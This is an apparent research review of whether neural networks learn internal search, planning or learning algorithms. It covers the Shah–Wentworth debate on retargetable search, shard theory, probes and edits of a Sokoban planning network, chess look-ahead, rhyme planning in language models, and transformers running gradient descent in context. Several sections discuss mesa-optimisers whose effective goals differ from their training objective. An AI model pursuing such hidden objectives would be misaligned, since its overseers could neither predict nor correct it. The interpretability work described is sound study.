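Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that the systems people care about probably won't perform retargetable search. He gave the idea that they would a low prior probability because he saw it as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, a subject people know very little about. He also thought that search takes too much computation. A model that can only do 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It could compare ten plans, or even a million, but then how it came up with those plans would matter most.

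The difference could be large when optimisation is measured in bits, as Hubinger and colleagues measure it. If only one plan in 10^100 is good enough, finding it takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million proposals supplies about 20 bits, so the process that generates the proposals has to supply the other 312. An analyst who retargets only the final choice leaves that process unchanged. If the process proposes only routes to doors, a final choice retargeted to red objects selects whichever of those routes passes the most red objects.

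A small selection step can still be useful. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is a large improvement for a model that can judge its own proposals. But a network could contain a search even if most of what an analyst needs to know lies outside that search.

Wentworth thought that Shah's point about efficiency only applied to brute-force search, and pointed to A* and relaxation. Shah answered that anyone who changed the goal of an A* search would have to change its heuristic too, and that powerful systems would presumably need very specialised heuristics. They turned out to be imagining different networks. Shah was thinking of one that is itself a big search with one fixed goal, and gradient descent would not push that network to keep its heuristics general. Wentworth was thinking of one that contains a search as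 a subroutine and calls it with many different goals.

Shah wasn't sure that the kind of network Wentworth described would count as a mesa-optimiser, because its mesa-objective was unclear. After Wentworth explained the outermost call, Shah agreed that training could plausibly produce such a network, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search.

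Shah and Wentworth disagreed about people in much the same way. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought one basically could. His example was a colleague who, over a couple of years, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, organised online events and shipped books abroad by Christmas. He argued that someone who can take on such varied jobs must have a planning ability that accepts new goals. He admitted that most people rely on habit most of the time, and that a person whose search had one permanent target would behave very differently from a normal human.

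Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If someone retargeted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but the heuristics for finding winning moves would be little help and the tables of solved endgames would be useless. Someone replied in the thread that a program so specialised wouldn't be a general intelligence, and that general systems will pose most of the danger. The commenter answered that general systems also have strengths and weaknesses, so one retargeted to a goal it had never trained on might work but lose out to rivals that kept their original goals. The dispute is then about how such systems would compete, which nobody can settle by inspecting a network.

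The argument resumed after OpenAI released its o-series, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models answered better when they used more computation on each question, and some readers took this as evidence against Shah's view. Shah replied that he had always expected longer thinking to help, and that this didn't imply a model had an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems capable of transforming society would have such a goal, and was unsure about later superintelligence. He agreed that users can already redirect a chatbot by changing its prompt, but said that if this remained true up to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to be a problem.

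Both sides argued from general ideas about efficiency and learning, and Shah's low prior reflected people's ignorance as much as the nature of networks. Researchers have since looked for search in networks trained to plan, and their results are better evidence than either side had in 2022.

### Whether "search" picks out anything in a network

Researchers looking for a search first need to know what would count as one. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that the 2019 definition can cover far too much. Sparse linear regression, which fits a formula to data while keeping most of its coefficients at zero, arguably searches for something that scores well on an objective. So does the attention step in a transformer, which scans many positions in the text and gives some more weight than others. If those count, every language model is a mesa-optimiser, and an analyst learns almost nothing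 from the label.

The essay compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster doesn't have time to work through a tree of possible moves, but years of doing so more slowly have shaped instincts that approximate what a search would have found. The essay predicts that networks will similarly rely on a messy stack of heuristics that borrows pieces of search algorithms without carrying any of them out cleanly. A "clean" search, in this sense, is roughly one that a short program could do by repeating the same simple step.

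The architecture is the main reason for this expectation. A tree search that had to stop when the network ran out of layers would probably do worse than good heuristics. Each layer also has its own weights, so to apply the same subroutine ten times, a network would have to learn it separately in ten places, which uses a lot of capacity. Networks can also overlap several computations in the same activations, so a dense bundle of heuristics may be a better use of that capacity.

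The essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. With tree search switched off, its network still plays very well, with an Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) of 3,055. This is weak evidence either way, as the essay acknowledges, because the network might be simulating moves internally, or it might have learned heuristics good enough to play well without simulating them.

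The essay also makes testable predictions. One concerns the knapsack problem, where the task is to fit the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. The standard textbook method builds a table of the best result for each smaller limit. The essay predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will learn neither this method nor the standard recursive one. It makes similar predictions for mazes and chess, and predicts that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go even though one tree search could handle both.

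A commenter disagreed about the knapsack problem, expecting a network with more layers than the largest weight to learn the textbook method after all. The commenter also thought the essay's points about space were inconsistent, because if networks can pack so much into each layer, they have room for a copy of a useful search in every one. The reply admitted uncertainty about the space argument and said that finding the textbook method would change the view defended in the essay "quite a bit".

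These arguments also apply only to a single forward pass. A language model that writes intermediate text runs through its layers again for every word, so it can repeat a step far more often than its depth allows in one pass. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* recognises this and places models with written reasoning and external memory further along its spectrum of worrying cases. The o-series and its successors rely on this repetition, so the limits on one pass are a poor guide to what such a model can do over a whole answer.

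If the essay is right about the weights, an analyst would still have to work out what the heuristics do together, and understanding one set might not help much with another. Understanding how a model plays chess wouldn't explain how it plays Go, let alone how it plans a business. The analyst would have to repeat the work for each subject, even if there were no further level below.

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, are less confident that search is absent, but they doubt that anyone would recognise it. Most people agree that A* is a search but disagree about natural selection and gradient descent, which also refine solutions over time. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of possible inputs down to one label, yet few people would say it searches in the worrying sense.

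A learned search might also look nothing like the examples in textbooks. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network might likewise search over compressed descriptions that an analyst can't decode, and the more efficient the compression, the more the descriptions will look like noise. It could also search over threats instead of moves, since any good plan has to deal with threats, and use them to narrow down the moves.

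This makes negative results hard to interpret. Suppose researchers train probes to detect candidate moves in a chess network's activations and find none. The network might not be searching, it might be searching over threats, or it might store candidate moves in a form those probes can't read. Positive results can mislead too. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" might be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is closely correlated with king safety.

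But NicholasKees and janus also give a reason to expect something like Wentworth's picture. Programmers divide code into functions so that a change in one place doesn't break everything else, and the same pressure might apply to gradient descent. If a search has to work for many goals, the goal has to come from outside the search. They suggest looking for that division between the search and whatever supplies its target. But nobody knows what form the target would take. In A* it's a destination, while in a learned search it might be spread across several kinds of description that don't correspond to solutions at all.

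Rubi Hudson tried to define search precisely enough to guide the work, and concluded in 2024 that the project may not be worth pursuing. Hudson compared generating options at random and keeping the best, improving a single option step by step, and repeatedly cutting the set of options in half. All three can reasonably be called searches, but they start from different places and do different things at each step. A definition that covered them all was so broad that Hudson called it useless, while a narrow one could miss whatever a network had learned. Even a confirmed search might have no consistent objective, and then finding it wouldn't reveal what the model was optimising for.

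Hudson suggested looking for the parts of a search instead, such as steps that generate, evaluate, compare or eliminate options. An experiment could test, for example, whether a circuit assigns scores to options. The analyst would still study the network's internals, but would no longer try to find one inner program with one goal. They would also have to find out how the parts combine, and Hudson warned that different combinations can produce the same result. For example, merging two options into one is equivalent to changing one of them and discarding the other.

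### Steering without comparing options

Some of this confusion comes from using one word for two kinds of optimisation. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, separates them in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can generate options, evaluate each one and keep the best. A control process acts on the world as it goes and cannot try out the alternatives. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with two ways of reaching a target. A heat-seeking missile keeps turning towards more heat. Someone who could teleport anywhere and back could instead visit many places and then choose the right one.

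Demski wrote his essay partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition covers selection and excludes control, a choice he thought "isn't obviously right". He gave no precise formal definition of the distinction, and later discussions treat it as a continuum. A thermostat is a standard example of control, but one could also say it searches over two options, "up" and "down".

A network that only steers has no list of candidates for a probe to find, so an analyst who looks for one will conclude that the network isn't an optimiser. The network could still reliably push the world towards some outcome. To predict that outcome, the analyst needs to know which actions the network takes in which situations, and where those actions lead over time. That may be harder than reading a goal from a search, because the outcome might not be represented anywhere in the network.

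On the other hand, some controllers that don't search are easy to retarget. Anyone can change a thermostat's set temperature by turning a dial. A Stockfish-like program does search, but it could need months of work on new heuristics before it was any good at collecting pawns. Whether a system searches is therefore a separate question from whether it has a separable goal, and the second matters more for correcting the system.

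An interpreter needn't select among options or steer toward a goal. The four-instruction machine does neither, so the doubts about whether "search" is a real category don't affect the argument about inner computers. The architectural points still apply to some extent, because an interpreter also has to repeat the same operations many times.

### Many drives instead of one objective

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope doubt that a trained agent has a single objective to find. According to their view, known as shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, in the kind of situation where they occurred, rather than being installed in the network as a goal. After many rounds of this, the agent has a collection of drives, or "shards", each of which influences its actions only in some contexts.

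An invented example shows how this differs from a hidden mesa-objective. A maze agent has one drive towards doors and another towards red objects. Write the strength of each drive in context c as w₁(c) and w₂(c), and let s₁(a) and s₂(a) measure how far action a satisfies each. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

w₁(c) s₁(a) + w₂(c) s₂(a)

Going left leads to a blue door, so it scores 1 for doors and 0 for red. Going right leads to a red key, so it scores 0 for doors and 1 for red. In bright mazes the drive towards doors has strength 0.8 and the drive towards red has strength 0.2, so the agent goes left. In dark mazes the strengths are 0.3 and 0.7, so it goes right. An analyst who reported that the agent "wants doors" would be correct about only half of the mazes, the bright ones. One could define a single objective that values doors more in bright mazes and red things more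 in dark ones, but the analyst would first need the full list of drives and contexts.

Retargeting such an agent would be harder, because changing one drive would leave the others in place. The second analysis would still be needed, and would instead examine the drives, the conditions that activate them, and how they combine when they conflict.

This view allows for some general-purpose machinery. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, writing in the same terms, expected many drives to use shared circuits for prediction and problem-solving, but not anything like a textbook tree search. These circuits resemble Wentworth's subroutine, except that there may be no permanent top-level process that calls them. The drive that starts a round of planning would depend on the situation, so an analyst would have to identify it each time. The commenter was more interested in what kinds of cognitive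 work a model does, and towards what ends, than in how much mesa-optimisation was going on.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares three competing views of the motivations an AI develops through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The first is that reward "chisels" context-dependent patterns into the AI. The second is that powerful AI systems will learn to pursue reward for its own sake, and the third is that they might end up with almost any long-term goal. All three are justified on the grounds that an AI with the motivation in question would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. High reward in training is therefore poor evidence for any one of them over the others.

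## Whether trained networks search before they act

Several teams have looked for planning inside trained networks instead of inferring it from their performance. Their results are easy to overstate because "planning" can mean several things. A network looks ahead if it represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the next one. It searches over alternatives if it also represents competing plans and chooses among them. It has an explicit objective if an identifiable part of it scores those plans. A chess network could look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with another.

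### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. Researchers use the game to test planning programs because the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

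In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban. They gave it no planning algorithm and no model of what each move would do. The best version of the network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". The network also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation it started earlier.

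After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A rival system designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute but no new information. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve in the same test.

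This evidence is behavioural, and Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. It shows that the network has a computation that keeps improving its answer when given more time. A search would do that, but so would a set of heuristics that repeatedly improves a single plan.

### Plans that researchers could read and rewrite

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this kind. They then trained probes on its activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own route. The simplest probes received only the activations for the square in question and had just 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to compute the answers themselves. They still did far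 better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with a short route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well.

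To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short one. For each possible answer k, such as "right" or "never", a probe has learned a direction w_k in activation space. The researchers edited the activations g at a square by adding that direction:

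g′ = g + w_k

They added the "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took its own long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 4% to 34% of levels on average.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the network represents moves many steps away and editing those representations changes what the agent does. The evidence for search over alternatives is weaker. It consists mostly of examples in which a plan changed, and the network can change a plan by repairing it, without comparing it to another.

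Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made this distinction explicit in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Working at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, they trained a close copy of the DeepMind network with 1.29 million weights. Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. On hard levels, their edits changed the direction of a push as intended 49% of the time on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried every other direction and counted a success if any of them worked. The edits seemed to fail mainly where the new push would have trapped a box.

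They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. Training apparently favoured these loops because they gave the network more time to compute. The plan improves faster during the loops than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops and raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. Much of the gain came from levels where the agent would otherwise have put its first box on a target too soon.

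But in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They couldn't train a probe to read the value of a plan. The thinking time a level needed also didn't track the number of positions A* had to examine. They revised part of that conclusion after studying the weights.

### The algorithm, on a board of nine squares

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has a memory of 32 "channels", which are sheets of numbers laid out like the board, with one number for each square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right. Of the 96 channels, 20 hold box moves, 10 hold the agent's moves and 29 combine several directions. The team called these 59 the path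 channels.

The network builds its plans with kernels, small patterns of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel lets the number on one square raise or lower the numbers on nearby squares. An invented level is small enough to work through by hand:

| A: box | B: floor | C: floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D: floor | E: wall | F: floor |
| G: wall | H: floor | I: target |

Suppose that there is one channel for each direction, and ignore where the agent has to stand. The network's algorithm then works roughly like this:

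1. **Start at both ends.** The box at A could go right or down, so the network puts positive values for "right" and "down" on A. A box at F would reach the target if the agent pushed it down, and a box at H would reach it if pushed right. F therefore gets "down" and H gets "right".
2. **Extend the paths.** "Right" spreads forwards from A to B, and "down" spreads from A to D. From the target's end, "down" spreads backwards from F to C, and "right" spreads from H towards G.
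3. **Join them.** A box that moves right from B arrives at C, which already has "down". There is now a complete path: right from A, right from B, down from C, down from F.
4. **Mark the obstacles.** G is a wall, so the network gives it a negative value. The "down" path through D runs into this wall, and so does the path that was spreading backwards from H.
5. **Prune.** The kernels that extend paths also spread negative values. The negative value at G weakens "down" at D and then at A, and it weakens "right" at H.
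6. **Choose.** "Right" and "down" at A suppress each other, and "right" is now stronger. It drives "down" towards zero, and the agent pushes the box right.

In the real network these steps overlap. Paths can also turn corners, but the kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so a path tends to continue in one direction until something blocks it. Other channels compute where the agent has to walk. To push a box down, for example, the agent must stand one square above it, so an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel, shifted up by one square.

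Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Some channels therefore hold moves that are roughly 10 to 50 steps away, and these are exempt from the competition in step 6. Once the first box has crossed, the later move passes into a short-term channel.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%. When the researchers edited box-movement channels, the agent's next action changed as intended 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than with the best earlier probe.

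They also disabled individual steps. When they set the kernels behind step 6 to zero, two equally good paths both stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a path through the wall. Over a larger sample, the same change prevented pruning in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

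The network failed on some large levels because its paths faded as they grew longer. The account also predicted that strengthening the weights that carry paths forward would help. When the researchers multiplied these weights by a modest factor, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, which has sixteen times the area of its training levels. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that they had trained from different random starting points.

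### What the Sokoban network selects for

In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they identified "plans, transition model, and sort of a value function" in the network. They call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

It is well established that the network represents plans. It also has a partial transition model, meaning a representation of what each move does. The kernels encode where a push takes a box, and the negative values exclude impossible moves. The network also keeps competing path segments active at once and selects among them. This is search over alternatives, although they are usually fragments and the network never lists complete plans.

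The value function is the weakest part of the claim. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so a network that had learned this objective should score longer paths lower. But the path channels don't record length. The network usually picks short paths because they join up first.

To separate the two, the researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter was two, the network chose the shorter one.

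The network's effective goal therefore differs from its training objective, though the difference is harmless and rarely shows in ordinary levels. The network also has no stored preference for short paths that an analyst could find and overwrite. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and whether this network meets it depends on what counts as explicit representation. The network certainly represents the target squares, but its rule for ranking routes to them exists only in the way the paths grow and compete.

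The result is still evidence against the view that networks only learn heuristics that resemble search. It also answers one doubt about whether training can produce search, at least for this architecture. The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, so gradient descent found it without great difficulty.

But the architecture made search unusually easy to learn. The network applies the same kernels at every square and on every tick, so it can learn one step of path-finding and repeat it, whereas a transformer would need a separate copy of that step in each layer. However, Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, which suggests that repeating the same layers isn't strictly necessary for planning.

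### Look-ahead in a chess network

The first evidence from a transformer came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally adds a hand-written tree search, but they examined the move the network chooses on its own, in a single forward pass. The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board.

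Activation patching showed that the network's activations at the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

That figure applies to positions where the network finds a single best line. The researchers also chose puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves. The experiment therefore shows that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. It also doesn't show that the network compares alternatives or has an objective.

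Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. There was also evidence that it considers several lines of play, which is closer to a search. The behaviour varied greatly between positions, so a result from one set of puzzles may not apply to another.

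Another follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally until something else overrode it. The paper concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". If that is right, an analyst could find the look-ahead, read the move it favours and still predict the wrong move. Shah's doubt about retargeting was that most of the work might happen outside the search. This result would add the concern that the search could work normally and still be overridden.

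### Rhymes that a language model prepares in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write a good rhyming couplet, it helps to have the rhyme in mind before starting the second line. In 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does something like this. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) describes the finding as a shift of the planning information to the line break, the last token before the second line.

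They looked for the same shift in 14 open models from three families. Probes at the line break could often predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The signal at the line break was also stronger in larger models. From the probe evidence alone, one would conclude that most large language models plan their rhymes at the line break.

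Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used that information. In one test, the first line ended in "fright", and they copied in activations from a run in which it ended in "fear". A successful patch makes the second line rhyme with "fear". The table gives the success rate when they patched every layer at one position, for a selection of the models:

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
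| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The others went back to the rhyme word itself each time, even though some had plenty of readable information at the line break. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

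In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word redirects the rhyme until around layer 30 of 62. After that, patching the line break has more influence, and succeeds 63% of the time at the best single layer. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, while patching the top five along this route recovered 90% of the single-layer effect. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough.

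The experiment shows that one model prepares for a later word. This look-ahead may be more limited than "planning" suggests, because the patch may transfer only a constraint such as "end with this sound" and not a chosen word. The experiment provides no evidence that the model compares or scores candidate endings. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally uses the information at the line break, or whether that information has an effect only when someone inserts it. Their method doesn't cover options that a model compares in written reasoning.

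### An agent with editable goals and no plans

*Searching for Goals*, an undated blog post, describes an attempt to retarget an agent in the way Wentworth proposed. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers hoped that a game with so many subgoals would produce a planner that accepts different targets.

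*Searching for Goals* first used probes to predict the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the game's own description of the scene were accurate too, because the scene usually makes the next sensible goal obvious. Editing the activations along the directions the probes had learned didn't change what the agent pursued.

Editing the weights worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and identified the weights that had changed most. They then copied between 500 and 50,000 of these into the original agent, at most 1% of its weights. The original then scored as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

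The researchers concluded that they had probably strengthened a reflex, although the result looks like a successful retargeting. The agent seems to respond directly to what is in front of it, and they found no long-range reasoning that they could aim at a new goal. This resembles Turner and Pope's drives more than a search with a goal slot. The method also depends on the agent having learned the relevant skills, so it may not work for arbitrary goals. The failed probes are weaker evidence, because the agent could represent a goal in a form that simple probes can't detect.

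In this respect the Craftax agent is closer to a thermostat than to Stockfish, because its behaviour was easy to redirect even though it apparently didn't plan. The Sokoban network does plan, but its preference among routes isn't held in a separate place where someone could change it.

### What the Sokoban analysis cost

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, an early talk about the FAR.AI project, Garriga-Alonso expected to find candidate plans inside a network, each with an evaluation that probes could read. The team found the plans, but the evaluations took a different form. The team needed two papers to establish this, in addition to the work by Bush and colleagues. It inspected all 96 channels by hand and could find no clear meaning for 21 of them.

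The account still doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. So researchers can't always predict which plan will form, though they can usually read it once it has formed.

This network was also small. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights, almost 100 times as many, and Gemma-3-27B has about 21,000 times as many. The work of interpreting a network needn't grow in proportion to its weights, but the Sokoban network was easier to interpret for other reasons too. Its channels are laid out like the board, so a researcher can look at one and see a path. The researchers also knew that a plan would consist of a direction for each square. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model's plan to write software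 or run a business.

Once Taufeeque and colleagues understood the channels, however, they could read the current plan directly from the activations, without repeating the analysis for each level. This is the favourable version of repeated interpretation, in which one laborious analysis of the network's mechanism makes each later reading easy. They also automated part of the labelling for their four other networks, using a simple test of which channels predict which future moves. When compared with their hand-made labels, the test found all four channels that output the next action and did moderately well on those that hold longer plans.

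Interpreting a frontier model would take far more automation, including tools that discover the parts of a plan instead of looking for parts that people have already named. Builders of such tools can test them on the Sokoban network, where the answer is mostly known, to check whether a tool finds the plan and whether it reports an objective that isn't there.

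## Whether trained networks contain learning algorithms

The Sokoban network makes a new plan for each level, but its knowledge of the game stays the same. Language models can apparently acquire new knowledge from their input. If a prompt contains the lines "4 → 9", "7 → 15" and "10 → 21", followed by "6 →", a capable model will continue with 13, even though the prompt never states the rule (double the number and add one). This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task because of the examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed.

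In-context learning is the clearest case of a network that needs analysing at two levels. The weights hold a learning rule, which is the same for every prompt. What the model learns from the examples in a prompt, such as "double and add one", exists only in the activations, and different examples would lead it to learn something else.

But examples in a prompt can also help without teaching the model anything. Three English words with their French translations may only indicate that the task is translation, which the model could already do. The activations then select a skill stored in the weights, where an analyst could look for it. To rule this out, researchers have mostly studied small networks on invented tasks whose answers the weights can't contain.

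### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

The best-understood inner learner does linear regression. Each example is a pair (x_i, y_i), and the learner tries to find a number w such that y = wx fits all N examples. Its error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i

If w starts at 0, this simplifies to Δw = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input x_q is then

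Δw · x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i x_q)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. At each position in the input, the layer produces a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query q by the key k_i of every example to get a match score, weights each value v_i by its score, and adds up the results. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Linear attention omits softmax, so its output is

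P Σ v_i (k_i q)

where P is another set of weights. If the weights make each key equal to x_i, each value equal to y_i, the query equal to x_q and P equal to η/N, the two formulas are identical. This construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who give it for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions and for any starting value of w.

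Here is an invented case with two examples, a new input of 3 and η = 0.2, so that η/N = 0.1:

| Input x | Output y | Match score (x × 3) | Score × y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30, and the layer multiplies this by 0.1 to predict 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction: Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and 1 × 3 = 3. Both examples fit y = 2x, so the right answer is 6 and one step has gone halfway.

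A second layer can take another step. The first layer, while making its prediction, also subtracts from each example's y the part that w = 1 already explains, which leaves 1 and 2. The second step adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to w, and the prediction rises to 4.5. A third layer would raise it to 5.25.

If the outputs in the prompt are −1 and −2 instead, the same weights learn w = −0.5 in the first layer and predict −1.5. Nothing in the weights distinguishes the two cases. The layer doesn't need to store w as a separate number, because it computes the prediction directly from the examples.

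### What training finds

The construction shows that a transformer could run gradient descent, but not that training would produce one that does. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems with ten input dimensions. They generated each problem from a new random rule, so the networks couldn't memorise the answers.

A single layer of linear attention learned the construction almost exactly. Across 10,000 new problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. The sensitivity of its output to each part of the new input also nearly matched, and these sensitivities fully define a linear rule. Two different algorithms might still agree on all this, so the researchers compared the weights too. When they corrected for scale and averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, the resulting network performed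 just as well. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant the paper calls GD++, which transforms the inputs before each step to correct for data that vary more in some directions than in others. To get this match for five separate layers, the researchers had to tune a step size and a correction for each layer, and averaging the weights no longer worked. With softmax attention, the match was more approximate. The evidence is therefore excellent for one simplified layer and weaker for networks that resemble real transformers.

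These networks were also trained specifically on regression problems, unlike language models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by training networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers, and the next item is the current one multiplied by a hidden matrix W, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new random W, so to predict well, a network has to estimate W from the items so far.

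The first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current position, so that each position held a pair: an item and the one that followed it. These pairs serve as training examples for the later layers. The researchers called the process mesa-optimisation, and gave its objective at step t as

L_t(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s_{j+1} − Φ s_j‖², summed over the items seen so far

Here Φ is the network's current estimate of W. The network holds this estimate in what the paper calls the model's short-term memory and revises it as each item arrives.

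When the researchers gave a single linear layer pairs that were already formed, it again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. They could describe a six-layer linear network with 16 numbers per layer and attention head instead of 3,200, but found the resulting formula hard to interpret as a learning algorithm. For standard seven-layer transformers, they relied on two less direct tests. As the sequence got longer, the networks' errors fell almost exactly as they would for seven steps of a proposed algorithm, and probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. A different algorithm that learned equally fast could also pass both tests.

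One rival explanation they did test was the induction head, a well-known circuit that finds the most similar earlier item and copies what came after it. Copying relies on softmax to pick the best match. But when the items had many dimensions, the researchers could replace the softmax attention in any layer except the first with a linear imitation, with very little loss of accuracy. That counts against copying as the explanation for these networks, although the first layer's pairing step is the same as an induction head's.

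### When training leads to gradient descent

Experiments on a few networks don't explain when an inner learner of this kind should appear. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that one does appear under certain conditions in the simplest version of the sequence task. Their network has one layer of linear attention and receives the pairs ready-made. Its important weight matrices start out diagonal (zero everywhere except on the diagonal), and the hidden matrix W is diagonal too. The first item of each sequence must also meet a condition, which holds, for example, if the item's coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. Under these conditions, training always ends with a network that takes one step of gradient descent, starting from zero.

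That step may still give bad predictions. Suppose that a coordinate of the first item, a, comes from a standard bell curve. In this task W never changes a coordinate's size, only its phase. After a long sequence, one gradient step with step size c predicts c·a² times the correct value. The ideal step size would be 1/a², which differs from sequence to sequence, but the weights can hold only one c. Training picks the value that minimises the average of (c·a³ − a)², which is

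c = E[a⁴] / E[a⁶] = 3/15 = 1/5

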